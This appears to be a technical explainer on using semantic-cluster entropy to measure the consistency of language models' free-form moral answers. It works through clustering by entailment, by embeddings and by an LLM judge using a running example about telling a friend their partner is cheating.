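# Semantic-cluster entropy as a measure of consistency in free-form moral answers

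## Why moral answers are grouped by meaning before they are scored

Semantic-cluster entropy measures how much a language model's answers to one question differ in meaning. A researcher collects several free-form answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes one number from the sizes of the groups. The number is low when nearly all the answers fall into one group and high when they are spread over many. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure under the name semantic entropy, as a way to judge when a model's answers to factual questions can be trusted. Other researchers have since used related measures to study moral consistency, which means giving answers with the same moral content when a question is repeated or reworded, whether or not those answers are correct.

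### Checking answers without an answer key

Most tests of language models compare each answer with one that people have labelled correct. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) argue in *SaGE* that this method fails for moral questions, which often have no universally agreed answer, and that tests should therefore measure consistency.

The general case for such checks comes from Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Suppose a forecasting model puts a 50% chance on Argentina winning the World Cup and a 40% chance on Argentina surviving the group stage. No team can win without surviving the group stage, so at least one forecast is wrong, and anyone can know this before the tournament starts. Fluri and colleagues write the rule as

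P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

where f is the model. If the inputs stand in relation P, the true answers must stand in relation Q, and a model whose outputs violate Q has made a mistake somewhere. The simplest case is invariance, in which equivalent inputs should get equivalent outputs. Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, using 200,000 positions that an observer can rotate or mirror without changing either side's chances. In 20.2% of them the program's evaluation moved by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1.

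Asking a model the same moral question twice is also an invariance check, but Fluri and colleagues' argument only partly applies, because it assumes that a true answer exists, even if nobody knows it. Someone who doubts that moral questions have true answers can accept that two replies conflict and deny that either is an error. Two weaker reasons to want consistency remain. First, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, point out that rule-based, consequence-based and virtue-based ethics all presuppose commitments that do not vary arbitrarily between equivalent situations. Second, inconsistent advice can affect users. Nokhiz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on trolley-problem dilemmas; the advice shifted users' own judgments, and the users underestimated how much. If the advice varies by chance, what users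 end up believing depends partly on chance too.

Some moral questions are hard, and a model's varied answers to them may partly reflect a real balance of considerations. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, then altered how each story was told. The models changed their verdict in 54.0% of the altered versions when they had first found nobody at fault, but in 8.9% when they had first blamed the other party. A consistency score therefore depends on the question as well as the model, so two models' scores are comparable only on the same questions.

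### Resampling and paraphrase

Two common ways to get several answers to one question are resampling and paraphrasing. Resampling means sending a language model the same question several times with random sampling switched on. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words and draws from them, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one. Paraphrasing means rewording the question while trying to keep its meaning.

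Resampling alone produces some disagreement. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral ratings in healthcare cases, asked 19 model configurations each question 10 times and recorded how often each configuration gave its most common rating. The median was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question, compared with 20% or 14% by chance. Agreement can be higher with yes-or-no answers. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated identical prompts days or weeks apart and got the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time from two Claude models, and 85.6% of the time from a third model, Luna.

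To show that paraphrasing affects verdicts, the change it produces must exceed the variation between identical runs. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, models failed to repeat their own verdict across three identical runs on 4 to 13% of the dilemmas. Small edits, such as changing the weather or dropping a sentence, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range and so may not reflect sensitivity to wording. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%, which random sampling cannot explain.

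Resampling answers to the same prompt can also miss inconsistency that rewording the prompt would reveal. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models for advice in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. For most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could cause more inconsistency at temperature zero than random sampling did with the wording fixed.

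Paraphrasing a question may subtly change its meaning. "Is it your place to report a partner's affair?" leans towards no, unlike "Should you tell a friend?" Bonagiri and colleagues had a language model write five paraphrases of each question and kept those that scored above 0.8 on an automatic quality measure. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers read 100 of the altered dilemmas. Both judged that all 100 kept the core conflict, and 94% passed every check for unintended changes.

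### Six answers and their entropy

Suppose a model has answered the question "Should you tell a friend that their partner is cheating?" six times:

1. You should tell your friend, who has a right to know.
2. Yes, speak up now, because finding out later would hurt far more.
3. Be honest with them. Silence would make you part of the lie.
4. Only if you are certain. A false accusation could wreck a good relationship.
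5. Wait until you have proof, then tell them, since they have a right to know.
6. You should not tell your friend. Stay out of it, because meddling could end a relationship that might have healed.

Answers 1 to 3 say tell, answers 4 and 5 say tell only if you are certain, and answer 6 says stay out of it. The three groups hold 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the answers. Shannon entropy turns these shares into one number:

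H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the groups, and p is the share of answers in each. With natural logarithms, the three groups contribute 0.35, 0.37 and 0.30, so H = 1.01. If all six answers fell into one group, H would be 0. If each answer were in its own group, H would reach its maximum for six answers, ln 6 = 1.79.

A program that counts exact strings gets that maximum because no two of the six answers are identical. Each has a share of 1/6, so H = 1.79, the same value as for six pieces of advice with nothing in common. Yet five of the six favour telling the friend, at least once the facts are certain. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes entropy over wordings as misleadingly high for this reason. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris"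 with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three strings and 0.33 after the two that mean Paris are merged.

Kuhn and colleagues calculate the shares from the probabilities that the model assigned to each answer. The calculation for the six answers counts them instead, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy. This version needs only the text of the answers, so it works on models whose internal probabilities are unavailable.

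Dividing by the maximum gives a normalised entropy, H / log n for n answers, which runs from 0 to 1 whatever the base of the logarithm. The grouping 3-2-1 gives 1.01 / 1.79 = 0.56, and counting exact strings gives 1. Some researchers subtract the result from 1, so that a high score means high consistency. The divisor also varies between studies. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew 15 answers per dilemma and divided by log K, where K is the number of verdicts on a fixed list (five in their study). With a list of three verdicts, the six answers about the friend would score 1.01 / ln 3 = 0.92 instead of 0.56, so a normalised score is hard to interpret without its divisor.

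### Why shared words are a poor guide

Counting the words two answers share takes less computation than grouping answers by meaning, but it can rate opposite answers as more similar than answers that agree. Jaccard overlap, for example, divides the number of different words that occur in both texts by the number of different words in the two together. Answers 1 and 2 give the same advice but have no words in common, so their overlap is 0, while answers 1 and 6 give opposite advice and share 6 of 25 words, an overlap of 0.24. The overlap is even higher for the verdicts alone, since "You should tell your friend" and "You should not tell your friend" share 5 of 6 words, or 0.83.

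Reversing a sentence's meaning usually takes one extra word, while restating it in new words replaces most of the original ones. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) found that, in a small set of sentences, reversals had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for faithful full rewrites.

*Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators* (Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2019) argues that BLEU and ROUGE, the standard word-matching scores in translation and summarisation research, can rate paraphrases too low and similarly worded sentences with different meanings too high, because they count shared runs of words. On a standard set of sentence pairs, BLEU had a correlation of 0.31 with human ratings of similarity, and ROUGE had 0.47. A neural network that Kané and colleagues trained to predict such ratings reached 0.92.

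Learned measures can still fail to handle negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) lists BERTScore, which compares words using learned vectors, among the metrics that fail to distinguish a sentence from its negated version. This mistake is serious for moral answers because the verdict often depends entirely on the word "not".

### What counts as the same moral answer

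The 3-2-1 grouping treated "tell" and "tell only if you are certain" as different answers and ignored the reasons given. Other groupings of the six answers are just as defensible.

| What must match | Groups | H | H / ln 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 / 6 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Verdict and its conditions | 1, 2, 3 / 4, 5 / 6 | 1.01 | 0.56 |
| Reason | 1, 5 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 6 | 1.56 | 0.87 |
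| Principle | 1, 3, 5 / 2, 4, 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

Grouping the answers by verdict puts five in favour of telling and one against. Grouping by reason puts only answers 1 and 5 together, because both appeal to the friend's right to know. Grouping by principle produces two groups, honesty (answers 1, 3 and 5) and avoiding harm (answers 2, 4 and 6). The harm group contains both "speak up now" and "stay out of it", so a model could get a perfect consistency score under this grouping while giving opposite advice.

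*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how participants in legal disputes agree on an outcome, and on narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 language models and found that in some of them the stated moral justification did not fit the action chosen.

The choice also has to produce a partition, meaning that each answer belongs to exactly one group. Kuhn and colleagues require an equivalence relation, which always produces one. Every answer must match itself, matching must work in both directions, and if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. "Roughly similar advice" fails the last condition. Answer 5 resembles answer 1 in its reason and answer 4 in its demand for certainty, but answers 1 and 4 share neither.

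Published methods differ in how they decide whether two answers are equivalent, and they do not always state their rule openly. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) explicitly counts two replies to a multiple-choice question as equivalent if they select the same option, whatever the reasoning. SaGE, the measure of Bonagiri and colleagues, compares one-sentence moral principles, or rules of thumb, that a language model derives from each question and answer. Kuhn and colleagues group two answers only if each implies the other, so an added detail can separate them. Farquhar and colleagues give an example about the launch of a television service, in which the method separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. A condition such as "once you have proof" also adds a detail, but in a moral answer that detail may be the most important part.

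Published results probably differ partly because studies compare answers at different levels of detail. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five frontier models kept the same two-way verdict on 9 or 10 out of 10 paraphrase pairs. Nokhiz and colleagues translated answers into formal statements about what is obligatory or permitted, checked for contradictions between any of those statements, and reported contradiction rates of up to 78%. Their models were much smaller and their prompts varied more, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of the level of detail. But a method that checks conditions and premises has many more opportunities to find a conflict than one that checks only yes-or-no verdicts.

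Finer categories also make the sorting less reliable. When two people labelled free-form replies for van Nuenen and Sachdeva, they agreed on 66.1% of them with five categories of blame and on 88.7% when the only question was whether the narrator was at fault.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) offers evidence that how answers are compared matters more than the formula applied afterwards. The researchers split every score of this kind into a rule for comparing two answers and a way of combining the comparisons. When they replaced only the rule, using one they had trained to detect whether two answers state the same fact, the detection of unreliable answers improved in 120 of 126 tests. The tests used factual questions, where "the same answer" has a fairly settled meaning. For a moral question, someone must first decide which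 of the four levels the rule should track.

### Stability and moral quality

Entropy does not measure which answer a model repeats. Six replies of "stay out of it" score 0, and so do six replies of "tell your friend" or six copies of an evasion such as "it depends on your values". Farquhar and colleagues accept the same limit for factual questions, where semantic entropy does not detect an error that a model makes in the same way every time.

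A training experiment at Google DeepMind shows that a model's moral answers can become more consistent without becoming more valid. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes a small model trained to write moral arguments that it preferred when acting as its own judge. Swapping the order of the options reversed its verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% afterwards. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. When the two sides of a conflict each told their own version, the model took the narrator's side both times in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% afterwards.

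## Semantic entropy with two-way entailment

Kuhn and colleagues use two-way entailment to group answers, putting two answers in the same cluster when each implies the other. Farquhar and colleagues kept the basic method in their 2024 *Nature* paper but changed the entropy estimate and loosened the test for longer answers.

### From sampled answers to clusters

For their main results, Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers to each question from OPT, a family of open language models. The entropy best separated right answers from wrong ones at a temperature of 0.5. Lower temperatures gave too little variety, and higher temperatures gave more wrong answers.

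To compare meanings, they used a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, a model that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns one of three labels. Entailment means the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction means it conflicts with the premise, and neutral means neither. Their classifier was DeBERTa-large, a small language model fine-tuned on MNLI, a large set of labelled sentence pairs. They ran it on each pair of answers in both directions, because entailment can hold in only one. For example, "You should tell your friend today" entails "You should tell your friend", but the pair fails the two-way test because the shorter sentence does not specify the day and so does not entail the longer one.

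Short answers often make sense only with the question. "Paris" alone states nothing, and neither does "Only if you are certain", the opening of answer 4 in the running example. Kuhn and colleagues therefore put the question in front of each answer before running the classifier. This step can distort the entropy. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, used semantic entropy to decide when to pass a query from a small language model to a larger one. They also used a DeBERTa classifier trained on MNLI, and wrapped each answer in a template with the labels "Question" and "Answer". The template lowered the entailment probabilities even for nearly identical answers, which raised the entropy. They attribute this to the classifier never having seen text in this format during training.

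Kuhn and colleagues assign the answers to clusters one at a time. The first answer starts a cluster. They compare each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster, add it to a cluster if the pair passes the two-way test, and start a new cluster if no pair passes. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it never revisits an assignment. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but if all ten mean the same thing, the procedure needs only nine comparisons.

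*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) still uses this procedure, with the same kind of classifier, and compares each new answer with one representative of each cluster. In some of its experiments, the software cut each pair of answers to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) before classifying it. Short factual answers fit within that limit, but two paragraphs of moral advice would not, so the software could cut a condition near the end before making the comparison.

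### Probability-weighted and discrete entropy

In the original formula, the probability of an answer s is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the probability of a cluster C is the sum over the answers in it:

p(C) = Σ p(s), for all s in C

H = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

In principle, these sums cover everything the model could say, but a researcher has only a sample and must estimate H from it. Kuhn and colleagues took the plain average of −log p(C) over the clusters they found. In their example about the capital of France, where "Paris" has a total probability of 0.9 and "London" has 0.1, this average is 1.20, far above the exact entropy of 0.33, because the rare cluster counts as much as the common one. Farquhar and colleagues switched to an average weighted by probability:

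H ≈ −Σ p log p / Σ p

This gives 0.33 in the same example, and they report much better results with it in practice. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) write the calculation in another form in *Semantic Energy*. They rescale the probabilities of the sampled answers to sum to one, add them up within each cluster, and apply the entropy formula directly to the totals.

The discrete version, which gave the value of 1.01 for the six answers about the friend, replaces these probabilities with counts:

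p(C) = number of answers in C / number of answers sampled

Only this version works when a model's token probabilities are hidden.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, point out that counting also avoids a problem with answers of different lengths. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so long answers get tiny probabilities. Suppose a model gives two answers, "tell" in ten tokens and "do not tell" in twenty, with an average token probability of 0.5 in both. The shorter answer has a probability of about 0.001 and the longer one about 0.000001. The weighted entropy is 0.01, which suggests near-perfect agreement even though the two verdicts are opposite. The discrete entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two answers.

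Researchers who want to keep the weights can use the average probability per token instead of the product, which makes the two answers equal again. Kuhn and colleagues did this in some cases, and noted that it assumes a model's uncertainty does not depend on the length of its answers. They found that the correction had a large effect on one set of questions, whose answers varied in length, and none on another with very short answers.

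Semantic entropy identifies wrong answers better than a simple count of clusters, but sometimes only slightly. Kuhn and colleagues compared the two by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, entropy scored 0.83 and the cluster count 0.79. On CoQA, where each question is about a supplied passage, entropy scored 0.77 and the cluster count 0.66.

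### Strict and relaxed entailment

The two-way test is strict. For longer answers, Farquhar and colleagues also used a relaxed rule they call non-defeating entailment, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other.

A relaxed rule is useful because the strict one separates answers that differ only in how much information they include. Hoche and colleagues tested NLI classifiers on 1,000 pairs of correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital. The average similarity was 0.29 on a scale where 1 means the same, and 0.27 for pairs of a full sentence and a bare name. Pishehvar and colleagues found the same problem in a model's answers about the capital of Australia. Several answers correctly named Canberra but added invented details about its region or history. No short answer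 entailed those details, so the normalised entropy reached its maximum of 1 even though nearly all the answers agreed.

The table applies both rules to verdicts like those in the running example. The labels are the ones a careful reader would give, but a classifier may give different ones.

| Answer A | Answer B | A to B | B to A | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You should tell your friend | You should let your friend know | entailment | entailment | same | same |
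| You should tell your friend | You should tell your friend, who has a right to know | neutral | entailment | different | same |
| You should tell your friend | You should tell your friend if you are certain | entailment | neutral | different | same |
| You should tell your friend | You should tell your friend only if you are certain | contradiction | contradiction | different | different |
| You must tell your friend | You may tell your friend | entailment | neutral | different | same |
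| You should tell your friend | You should not tell your friend | contradiction | contradiction | different | different |

The two rules disagree whenever one answer says more than the other. The relaxed rule groups two answers together even if one adds a reason, such as "who has a right to know", which suits a researcher interested in verdicts. But it also groups "must" with "may", which loses the difference between a duty and a permission. Every label in that row is correct, so a better classifier would not help.

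"Tell" and "tell only if you are certain" are harder to label because the result depends on how one reads them. If "tell" means "tell whether or not you are certain", it conflicts with "only if", and both rules keep the answers apart. A classifier might instead treat the conditional answer as a weaker form of "tell". The labels are then entailment and neutral, and the relaxed rule merges the two answers. Suppose the six answers are reduced to their verdicts, and "certain" and "have proof" count as the same condition. The strict rule then gives the 3-2-1 grouping and an entropy of 1.01, while the relaxed rule with the weaker reading gives a 5-1 grouping and an entropy of 0.45.

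Under a third reading of the conditional answer, "tell only if you are certain", the relaxed rule could put it in the same cluster as the refusal, "do not tell". In formal logic, the conditional answer means only "do not tell unless you are certain", which "do not tell" implies. Most people hear it as advice to tell once they are certain, but that part of its meaning comes from how people use "only if" in conversation, and a classifier may miss it.

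Cutting the answers down to their verdicts matters as much as the choice of rule. The full versions of answers 1, 2 and 3 share the verdict "tell" but give different reasons, and none of them implies another. The strict rule therefore puts each of the six full answers in its own cluster, giving an entropy of 1.79, the same as for exact strings. Pishehvar and colleagues solved their version of this problem by extracting a short final answer before clustering. With moral answers, whether a condition is kept then depends on the extraction step, and this is harder to settle when answers are several sentences long.

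### When the order of the answers changes the result

Greedy assignment compares each new answer with only one member of a cluster. This is safe if sameness is transitive, meaning that A matches C whenever both match B. Two-way entailment is always transitive in logic. *Propaganda AI* (2025) assumes this transitivity when it assigns answers in sequence, but it tests entailment with the language model GPT-4o-mini instead of an NLI classifier.

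Real classifiers make errors, so their labels may not fit together in this way. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their test sometimes matches answers that are not quite equivalent, and that the clusters might then depend on the order of the comparisons. They inspected their results and found this was not a noticeable problem, since most of the equivalences were clear-cut. However, the answers they tested were short and factual.

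The relaxed rule can fail to be transitive even when every label is correct. Take three answers adapted from the running example:

- A: Tell your friend now.
- B: Tell your friend.
- C: Wait for proof, then tell your friend.

A and C both entail B, because both recommend telling the friend at some point. B contradicts neither, since it gives no time. So B matches both A and C, but A and C contradict each other. The greedy procedure's result therefore depends on the order of the answers.

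| Order | Clusters | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A and B / C | 0.64 |
| A, C, B | A and B / C | 0.64 |
| B, A, C | A, B and C | 0 |
| B, C, A | A, B and C | 0 |
| C, A, B | C and B / A | 0.64 |
| C, B, A | C and B / A | 0.64 |

When A comes first, B joins its cluster, but C doesn't match A and starts its own. When B comes first, A and C both match it and the entropy is 0, the score for perfect consistency. The order in which a model produces its samples is unrelated to its moral views, but it affects whether the model looks consistent. Averaging over all six orders would give an entropy of 0.42.

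Clusters can also be formed in a way that does not depend on order, but the same conflict remains. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting false answers to questions about images, links every pair of answers that entail each other and then merges all answers connected by a chain of links. With the relaxed rule for links, this method would always put A, B and C together, so "now" and "wait" would count as the same advice. Requiring each answer to match every member of its cluster would always give two clusters and an entropy of 0.64, but the order would still determine whether B joined A or C.

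### How well the classifier matched human labels

Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand for sameness of meaning, and the two-way rule matched their labels in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. At the TriviaQA error rate, the rule would misjudge about three of the 45 pairs among ten answers.

These figures are weak evidence about moral answers, because the correct answers in TriviaQA are mostly single words or very short phrases, and those in CoQA are only sometimes longer. A moral answer usually contains a verdict, a reason and perhaps a condition, and two answers can differ in any of these.

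Overall accuracy also does not show how often the classifier recognises a real difference in meaning, such as the one between "tell" and "do not tell". In a moral consistency test, that rate is more important than overall accuracy. On CoQA, ten answers fell into an average of 1.27 clusters when the model answered correctly and 1.77 when it did not. Most pairs of answers therefore probably meant the same thing, and a classifier that labelled every pair "same" would also have scored well.

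The agreement was also lower on unusual text. At a temperature of 1.5, the model often produced meaningless combinations of words from the supplied passage. Kuhn and colleagues checked 100 of the classifier's decisions at that setting and found that only 61% were right.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe a case where their system wrongly merged two answers, the opposite of its error in separating the dates in their television example. The question asked which organ encephalitis inflames, and the system put "brain" and "central nervous system" into one cluster, although only one of them is correct. They strongly recommend that anyone who uses the method in practice look at real examples from their own application.

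### Obligations and permissions

Moral answers rely on words such as "must", "should" and "may". Recent evidence on how models process these words comes mainly from large language models rather than small NLI classifiers, but it is still relevant because Farquhar and colleagues also used a general-purpose language model to judge entailment. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on 640 one-step inferences about obligation and permission. Without worked examples, the models got 70% to 84% right. They did better, 76% to 94%, on a matching set about what is certain or possible.

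Most of the models often rejected the simple inference from "you must do this" to "you may do this", but accepted its logical equivalent, from "you may not" to "it is not the case that you must". The wording explains part of the failure. For example, GPT-4o rejected the inference from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health" because it interpreted "can choose to" as making the matter optional. With one worked example of each pattern, its accuracy on the whole set rose from 84% to 97%. The mistake does not affect the strict rule, which separates a duty from a permission anyway. Under the relaxed rule, the mistake would happen to keep the two apart when correct labels would merge them.

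Ichida and Meneguzzi (2021), in *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses*, trained a small NLI classifier on 570,000 sentence pairs based on descriptions of pictures and ran it in both directions on pairs of conflicting contract clauses. In one pair, the purchaser "shall" be responsible for property taxes in one clause and "may" be responsible in the other. The entailment probability was 0.96 from "shall" to "may" and 0.88 in the other direction, so even the strict rule would treat the duty and the permission as the same. For a second pair, about delivering products, the probabilities were 0.71 and 0.30, and neutral was the more likely label in the second direction. The strict rule would separate that pair and the relaxed rule would merge it. The classifier was much weaker than DeBERTa-large, and its training sentences were all in the present tense, so the exact numbers do not carry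 over. But its training data contained no duties or permissions, and a classifier of any size can have that gap.

The choice of words can affect the result even when the advice is the same. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) reports that language models are more likely to judge that a sentence expresses an obligation if it contains "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". In *The Deontic Gap* (2026), eleven language models giving advice used such words 13 to 34 times per 10,000 words, compared with about 48 to 51 times for people. Much of the advice in a moral consistency test will therefore recommend an action without these words, as answer 3 does ("Be honest with them"). A judge that relies on the keywords could separate that answer from "You should be honest with them". Neither study tested pairs of answers like these.

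### Negation

A classifier for moral answers also has to handle negation. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, found that this remains difficult for BERT and RoBERTa, older models of the same type as DeBERTa. On CondaQA, a test with questions about passages that contain negation, BERT-large answered 46.8% correctly after training on the task. The test also groups questions about slightly altered versions of a passage, and BERT-large got every question right in only 2.2% of the groups. Extra training on sentences with negative prefixes and suffixes, as in "uncomfortable" or "careless", raised these figures to 50.1% and 6.7%. Such words are common in moral language, as in "it would be dishonest to stay silent", where "dishonest" expresses negation without the word "not".

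The weakness depends strongly on the training data. When Tan and Blanco trained similar models directly on two sets of NLI problems about negation, accuracy exceeded 99% on several parts of the tests. This accuracy on familiar patterns may not carry over to classifiers trained on general sentence pairs, which most researchers use for semantic entropy.

Ichida and Meneguzzi found that their classifier often missed contradictions when the negation was in the premise. The two-way test runs each pair in both directions, so a sentence with "not" is the premise in one of the two runs. Under the strict rule, a missed contradiction causes a wrong merge only if the classifier returns entailment in both directions. The relaxed rule depends more on detecting contradictions, because it merges two answers if one direction is labeled entailment and the other isn't labeled contradiction.

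### Conditions and exceptions

NLI models may wrongly treat conditional advice as unconditional. *Let's CONFER* (2025) tested NLI models on "if" sentences and found that they often labelled neutral pairs as entailment, though it tested presuppositions rather than advice. If the same error occurs with advice, a classifier will label "You should tell your friend if you are certain" as entailing "You should tell your friend". The reverse entailment is correct, so the pair passes even the strict test and the score does not reflect the condition. In the running example, this would lower the entropy from 1.01 to 0.45.

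A classifier can also fail to distinguish between different conditions. In one of Ichida and Meneguzzi's contract pairs, one clause stated that taxes appear as separate items on an invoice "where applicable", and the other that they appear along with the other items "if shipping products". The clauses conflict, but the classifier assigned entailment a probability of 0.91.

When one sentence contains "unless", the correct label can depend on facts outside the pair. *LOGicalThought* (2025) builds test items by adding an exception to a statement that follows from a given text. The label stays entailment if the text shows that the exception does not apply, and becomes contradiction if the exception applies. Similarly, "tell your friend unless they have asked not to know" agrees with "tell your friend" in some situations and conflicts with it in others. The question about the cheating partner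 does not specify whether the friend has asked not to know, so it supports only the neutral label.

An NLI model may also misjudge advice that acknowledges a downside. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found that an NLI model sometimes treated "even though" as if it denied the clause after it. In one example, Jesse helped someone even though Jesse had homework to do, and the model gave a high contradiction score to a statement that this sentence supported. "Even though it will hurt, tell your friend" has the same structure. If a classifier wrongly labels it as contradicting "It will hurt, but tell your friend", both the strict and relaxed rules will count the two answers as different advice.

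## Grouping by embedding similarity or by an LLM judge

Researchers have two main alternatives to an entailment classifier. They can turn each answer into a sentence embedding, a vector that represents the text, and group answers whose vectors are close together. Or they can ask another language model, called an LLM judge, which answers mean the same thing. The entropy formula is the same either way.

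### How embeddings form clusters

Developers train embedding models to place texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two texts' vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, forms clusters with a short procedure:

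1. Take the first answer that has no cluster yet and make it the seed of a new one.
2. Add every other unassigned answer whose cosine similarity to the seed reaches a chosen cutoff.
3. Repeat until every answer has a cluster.

The result can depend on the order of the answers, as it can with an entailment classifier. Suppose the vectors of three answers lie in a plane at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. Neighbouring answers then have a similarity of 0.87, and the outer two have a similarity of 0.50. With a cutoff of 0.8, the answers form one cluster if the middle one comes first and two clusters if an outer one does. The choice of cutoff is also a matter of judgment. For example, *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) used 0.75 after an evaluation by native speakers.

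Azizi collects several answers to each of several rewordings of a question, which helps to separate the effect of rewording from that of random sampling. One version of the calculation takes the entropy of all the answers together and subtracts the average entropy within each wording. Suppose a model answers two wordings of a moral question four times each. If it always says "tell" to one wording and "do not tell" to the other, the total entropy is 0.69 and the entropy within each wording is 0, so the rewording accounts for all of the disagreement. If its answers split two against two on both wordings, the total entropy and the average within wordings are both 0.69, so the rewording accounts for none of the disagreement. Azizi applied the method to factual questions, and the main results use a related entropy computed directly from the embeddings.

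Another option is a density clustering algorithm such as DBSCAN. It starts a cluster from an answer that has enough neighbours within a set radius, adds those neighbours, and repeats the step for each added answer that also has enough neighbours. Answers in sparse regions end up outside every cluster, and the researcher must decide how to count them. In a moral consistency test, such an answer could be the only one that gives the opposite advice, so discarding it would make the model look more consistent than it is.

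*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared several grouping methods with a human annotator's grouping of answers to 131 questions that have more than one correct answer, such as a request to name a piece by Beethoven. On questions where the answers had several meanings, DBSCAN on embeddings agreed with the annotator on 82% of pairs, an entailment classifier on 85% and an LLM judge on 84%. Raising DBSCAN's radius from 0.05 to 0.15 cut its agreement to 66%. With a suitable radius, embeddings can therefore nearly match the other methods on answers of a few words.

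### Embedding Semantic Entropy

Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, choose the number of clusters based on the answers. They join each answer to its question, as Kuhn and colleagues do before testing entailment, and embed the combined text. They then use K-medoids, which picks K of the answers as cluster centres, chosen to keep the other answers close to them, and assigns each remaining answer to its nearest centre.

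The method tries different values of K, starting at 2, and scores each grouping with the Davies–Bouldin index:

DB = (1/K) Σ max (Sᵢ + Sⱼ) / Mᵢⱼ

Here Sᵢ is the spread of the answers within cluster i, and Mᵢⱼ is the distance between clusters i and j. The formula takes each cluster's largest ratio with any other cluster, then averages these ratios. A low value means tight, well-separated clusters. The method rejects any grouping that contains a very loose cluster and stops adding clusters when the index no longer improves much. Finally, it computes the entropy from the probabilities of the answers in each cluster.

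Raveendran and colleagues tested this on four open models with about 7 billion parameters and five sets of short questions, drawing ten answers per question. Their measure separated right answers from wrong ones as well as or better than every alternative in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Its margins over ordinary semantic entropy were often small. On TriviaQA, their measure had an AUROC of 0.796 against 0.791 for semantic entropy with Falcon-7B-Instruct, and 0.801 against 0.784 with LLaMA-2-7B, with uncertainties of 0.02 to 0.03. The experiment supports replacing the entailment classifier with embeddings for short factual answers, but it is weaker evidence that embeddings work better.

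Two features of the method cause problems for moral answers. Raveendran and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each model and question set by checking which values best separated right answers from wrong ones, but moral questions usually have no answer key. The method also allows a single cluster only when all the embeddings are virtually identical. Ten copies of "Paris" meet that condition, but ten paragraphs of moral advice will not, so the method would split them into at least two clusters even if they all recommended the same action for the same reason. If it counted answers instead of weighting them by probability, the lowest entropy it could give them would be 0.33, for a split of nine against one.

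### The case against strict entailment

Embeddings can avoid the strict two-way test's problem with extra detail. Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, report the same problem and argue that phrasing and the order of information can also cause it. They give three examples of pairs of answers that DeBERTa-large rejected but an embedding model rated as very similar. In one pair, the first answer stated that mitochondria produce energy "for the cells" and the second that they provide it "to cells in the body". Their cosine similarity was 0.974. Two answers about heating ice, which described melting and boiling in different orders, had a similarity of 0.893.

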